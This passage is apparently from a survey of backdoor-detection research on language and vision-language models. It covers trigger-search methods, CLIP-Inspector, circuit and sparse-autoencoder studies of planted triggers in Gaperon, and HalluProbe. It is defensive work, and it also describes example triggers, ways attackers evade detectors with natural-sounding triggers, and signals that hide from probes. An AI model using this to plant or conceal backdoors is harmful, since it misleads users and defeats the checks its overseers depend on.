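Li and colleagues tested the method on ten copies of Flan-T5-small, a small language model, and planted a backdoor in five of them. The trigger was "Tell me seriously." and the target was "positive". In every backdoored model, "seriously" ranked between second and fifth among single tokens. The full phrase ranked first in one model and second in another. They also compared the two classes in each model by how often and how confidently the best triggers worked. The five true targets were clearly separate from the other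 15 combinations of model and class, but they gave no numerical cut-off for judging a new model.

### CSO-LLM: penalising the natural direction

The follow-up paper, *CSO-LLM*, drops the list of excluded words and improves the penalty. It adapts class subspace orthogonalization, which suppresses a class's natural features in image classifiers. The new penalty is

$$C_t(z) = \text{mean}_{x,\,x'}\; \cos\big(\phi(x,i,z) - \phi(x,i),\;\; \phi(x',i) - \phi(x,i)\big)$$

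where φ gives the activations of a middle layer at the last token, *x* comes from another class and *x'* from class *t*. The first difference is the shift that the trigger causes. The second is the direction from the original review to a genuine member of class *t*. "Magnificent" moves a bad review towards real good reviews, so its cosine is positive. A planted phrase can produce the same answer without moving the review in that direction. The search maximises the margin minus λ*C*ₜ(*z*).

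Li and colleagues show the effect on single tokens in a backdoored Flan-T5-small with the same trigger phrase:

| Token | Penalty | Rank by margin alone | Rank with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| adept | 0.368 | 3 | 4,350 |
| infectious | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

Selecting words by margin alone would have kept "seriously" out of the pool of 20. Excluding suspicious words outright could also have removed it, because the backdoored model gave "seriously" on its own at least a 98% probability of being positive.

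A faster version uses gradient descent again. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and this version searches over those numbers directly. It took 20 minutes on a model with 600 million parameters and two classes, while the search over real words took 1,400 minutes. But the embeddings it finds may not match any real words, so the method can identify the target class without giving the defender a readable trigger.

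Both versions require choosing a layer and a value of λ. Li and colleagues make copies of the suspect model, plant a known backdoor in half of them, and see which settings let the detector find it, so they don't need a separate clean model. The detector then checks whether the largest class margin is suspiciously high.

### How often the word search names the right class

Li and colleagues tested four language models on film reviews, which have two classes, and on questions sorted into seven topics. The triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". The table adds up their published results, counting a backdoored model as detected only if the method identified the right target class. PICCOLO and DBS are earlier methods. PICCOLO searches over embeddings, and DBS searches over weighted mixtures of tokens.

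| Method | Reviews: targets named (of 280) | Reviews: clean models flagged (of 40) | Topics: targets named (of 200) | Topics: clean models flagged (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real words | 259 | 3 | 189 | 2 |
| CSO-LLM, embeddings | 239 | 4 | 173 | 6 |
| Margin alone, real words | 14 | 36 | 0 | 40 |
| PICCOLO | 195 | 6 | 44 | 2 |
| DBS | 114 | 29 | 50 | 25 |

Without the penalty, the word search flagged almost every clean model and hardly ever identified the right target. Natural words therefore cause far more errors here than natural features usually do in images. PICCOLO did reasonably well on reviews, but there were only two classes, so a random guess would be right half the time. It did much worse on seven topics.

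The search over real words also recovered 659 of the 720 tokens in the planted phrases, while PICCOLO recovered 40. PICCOLO still identified most of the target classes on film reviews, so a defender can find the target class even when the reconstructed trigger is wrong, in text as well as in images.

An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that naturally suggests the target. With "magnificent" as the trigger, the word search still detected all ten backdoored models, but with "fabulous magnificent" it detected none. That attack is easier to notice in use because other positive words, such as "excellent", also worked as triggers, with a median success rate of 42%. ONION, a filter that removes words that look out of place in a prompt, also found both trigger words, although it misses "Tell me seriously".

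*BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write triggers, but it identifies the target label from how poisoned examples behave during training, which a defender who has only the finished model can't observe.

### CLIP-Inspector: a limit on the trigger instead of a score for its size

CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers in a shared space, and classifies an image by finding the class description closest to it. A company can adapt CLIP to its own classes by prompt tuning, which leaves the image and text encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network that adjusts the class descriptions for each image. The BadCLIP attack plants a backdoor in that small network. Its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, which barely changes the image's representation but shifts the class descriptions so that the target class's description is closest.

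The search is over pixels again, so gradients work. Trigger size does not, because the attacker's pattern covers the whole image. A search that minimises the number of altered pixels tends to push a few of them to extreme values, and cannot reproduce a pattern that changes every pixel slightly. *CLIP-Inspector* therefore gives every class the same limit and asks how well a trigger can work within it:

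$$\max_{\delta_c} \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[\ell_c(x+\delta_c) - \max_{k \ne c} \ell_k(x+\delta_c)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta_c\rVert_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255}$$

Here ℓ is the similarity between an image and a class description. No pixel value can change by more than 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. *D* contains 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of the candidate classes. These images naturally look little like any candidate, but the backdoor sends even unrelated images to its target class.

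After 32 steps per class, the method measures the trigger's success rate on other images and the average loss during the search. Its score is

$$S(c) = z_{\text{success}}(c) - z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

where each *z* is the number of standard deviations above the average of all classes. A target class should combine a high success rate with a low loss.

The developers trained one clean and four backdoored models on each of ten datasets. The table shows how many of the 40 target classes each method flagged, and how many clean classes it flagged by mistake. "Brighten and darken" is the optimiser of Tao and colleagues.

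| Method | Targets flagged (of 40) | Clean classes flagged | Time for 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CLIP-Inspector* | 37 | 3 | under 1 hour |
| *Neural Cleanse* | 4 | 140 | 6 hours |
| Brighten and darken | 24 | 55 | 8 hours |

*CLIP-Inspector* also correctly classified 47 of the 50 models as backdoored or clean. It missed two backdoors and flagged one clean model. It failed to identify the target class in three backdoored models, so it must have detected the backdoor in one of them but named the wrong class. The errors came from datasets whose classes are hard to tell apart, such as types of aircraft. The false positive rate remains uncertain because only ten of the models were clean.

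The developers also trained models to respond only to the exact trigger and to ignore close copies of it. This training lowered the success of the reconstructed triggers by about 20%, but the method still detected the backdoors. It also lowered the success of the attacker's real trigger by 30% to 40%.

### Following a known trigger through a language model

Studies of internal paths in language models have used Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes them switch to German. The target is a behaviour rather than a class, but researchers can easily measure it by comparing the logits of French and English words.

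The main tool is activation patching. Researchers run the model once with the trigger intact and once with it destroyed. They copy one component's value from the first run into the second and measure how much of the French output returns. Copying in the other direction shows whether the backdoor needs that component.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and compared the real trigger with fake Latin phrases of the same length. In a separate experiment without triggers, they looked for the heads that carry the language of ordinary text. Three to six of the ten most important heads were the same in both experiments, depending on the model and language, whereas chance would usually produce no overlap. The backdoor therefore relies partly on components that the model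 already uses for French and German, which makes it harder to recognise as a separate path.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) follows the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. In early layers, many attention heads gather the trigger's tokens into the last position of the prompt, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. In the last layer, the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, turns the signal into higher logits for French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

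In many of the middle layers, simple classifiers trained to recognise French activations labelled the triggered text as English. But corrupting the last position at any layer removed nearly all of the French effect, so those layers still carried the signal. A defender checking them for signs of French would have missed it. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the direction for ordinary French, but they found that direction poorly defined in the layers where the signal was hidden. The corruption experiments are therefore stronger evidence than this geometric explanation. Corrupting the last position is a poor repair, because it can make the model write nonsense.

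### Features that detect a trigger may not control it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to divide Gaperon's activations more finely. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They compared prompts containing the trigger with ordinary translation requests and other text to separate features of the trigger from features of French or German in general.

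They then tested the features with ablation and steering. Ablation removes a feature while the trigger is present to see whether the model stops switching language. Steering adds the feature to a prompt without the trigger to see whether the model starts switching.

At layer 15 of the larger model, they found features that separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its result). Only the residual-stream features gave strong control over the output. In the best French run, ablating the selected features cut French continuations from 82% to 3%, and steering with one feature produced French in 89% of prompts without a trigger. One attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but ablation in that run had no effect and steering produced French only 1% of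 the time. A path method that selects neurons because they respond to triggered inputs could therefore pick many that have little effect on the answer.

All three studies start from a known trigger and target, so they explain how a backdoor works but do not discover an unknown target. Antoun and colleagues came closest to a blind search when they trained autoencoders on text without the trigger. Some of the resulting features could still steer the model into French or German more than 90% of the time. But a clean bilingual model presumably has features for writing French too, so finding such a feature would not reveal a backdoor. Antoun and colleagues conclude that tracing the route from trigger to behaviour still requires comparisons with triggered prompts.

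### When there is no list of classes

For a model that generates free-form text, the defender can look for the target phrase instead of the trigger. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, relies on the strong links that training on a fixed response creates between the response's tokens. According to Reese and colleagues, BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of the target, and it won both TrojAI rounds on large language models. The vocabulary takes the place of the list of classes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a related sign they call sequence lock, in which a backdoored model generates its target sequence with unusually high and steady confidence.

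These methods work better when the backdoor's target is a fixed response than when it is a general behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which has no particular wording. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) searches for the trigger that makes the output most harmful. The defender therefore has to assume that the target is harmful content, and the search would find a backdoor that makes the model reply in French only by chance.

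*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) introduces Microsoft's scanner, which does not require the trigger or target to be known in advance. The scanner tries to make the model repeat poisoned examples that it memorised in training, then looks for recurring pieces of text that could be the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with an insecure-code backdoor. It can miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. This is a harder case than a planted phrase because a topic has no fixed wording to memorise.

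### HalluProbe: looking for a word that keeps appearing

Vision-language models write text about images, and an attacker can train one to replace a word in its descriptions whenever a trigger is present, for example writing "dog" instead of "person". Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, argue that this training also makes the model more likely to write "dog" without the trigger. The contents of the image normally hide this tendency, so HalluProbe exposes it by making the image harder to see.

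The method adds heavy noise to a clean image *V* to get *V'*, then changes the score of each possible next word *w*:

$$\ell'(w) = (1+\lambda)\,\ell(w \mid V') - \lambda\,\ell(w \mid V)$$

Here ℓ is the word's logit, and λ is 1. The formula favours words that become more likely when the image is unclear. These are often hallucinations, or things that the image does not show. In one example, a backdoored model correctly described a skier in mid-air, but with the changed scores it described a skiing dog.

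HalluProbe also generates a second description with a method that suppresses hallucinations, and keeps only the words from the first description that are missing from the second. It repeats this for 100 images and pools the words. The detection score is the most common word's share of the pool minus the second most common word's share. If "dog" made up 6% of the pool and the next word 2%, the score would be 0.04, above the cut-off of 0.023. In a clean model the hallucinated words should vary from image to image, so the gap between the top two words should be small.

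Guo and colleagues tested three models and six attacks, with 24 backdoored and 24 clean versions for each combination. HalluProbe flagged 405 of the 432 backdoored versions and one or two of the 24 clean versions in each test. *Neural Cleanse*, which they adapted to these models, flagged 215 of the backdoored versions. The results were similar when they replaced other words, such as "car" with "truck".

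These figures measure only whether HalluProbe flagged the model. Guo and colleagues do not report how often the most common hallucinated word was the attacker's target, so its success rate at naming the target is unknown. In an attack with three targets, "cat" stood out most in the hallucinations even though the trigger for "dog" worked more often. Setting the cut-off required example models with a known backdoor, although one cut-off worked for all three models and six attacks. Guo and colleagues report no tests on clean-label attacks and suggest that defences applied while a model is in use may suit those better. All the backdoors they tested replace one word with another. A backdoor that changes the language or tone of an answer might not make any single word stand out.
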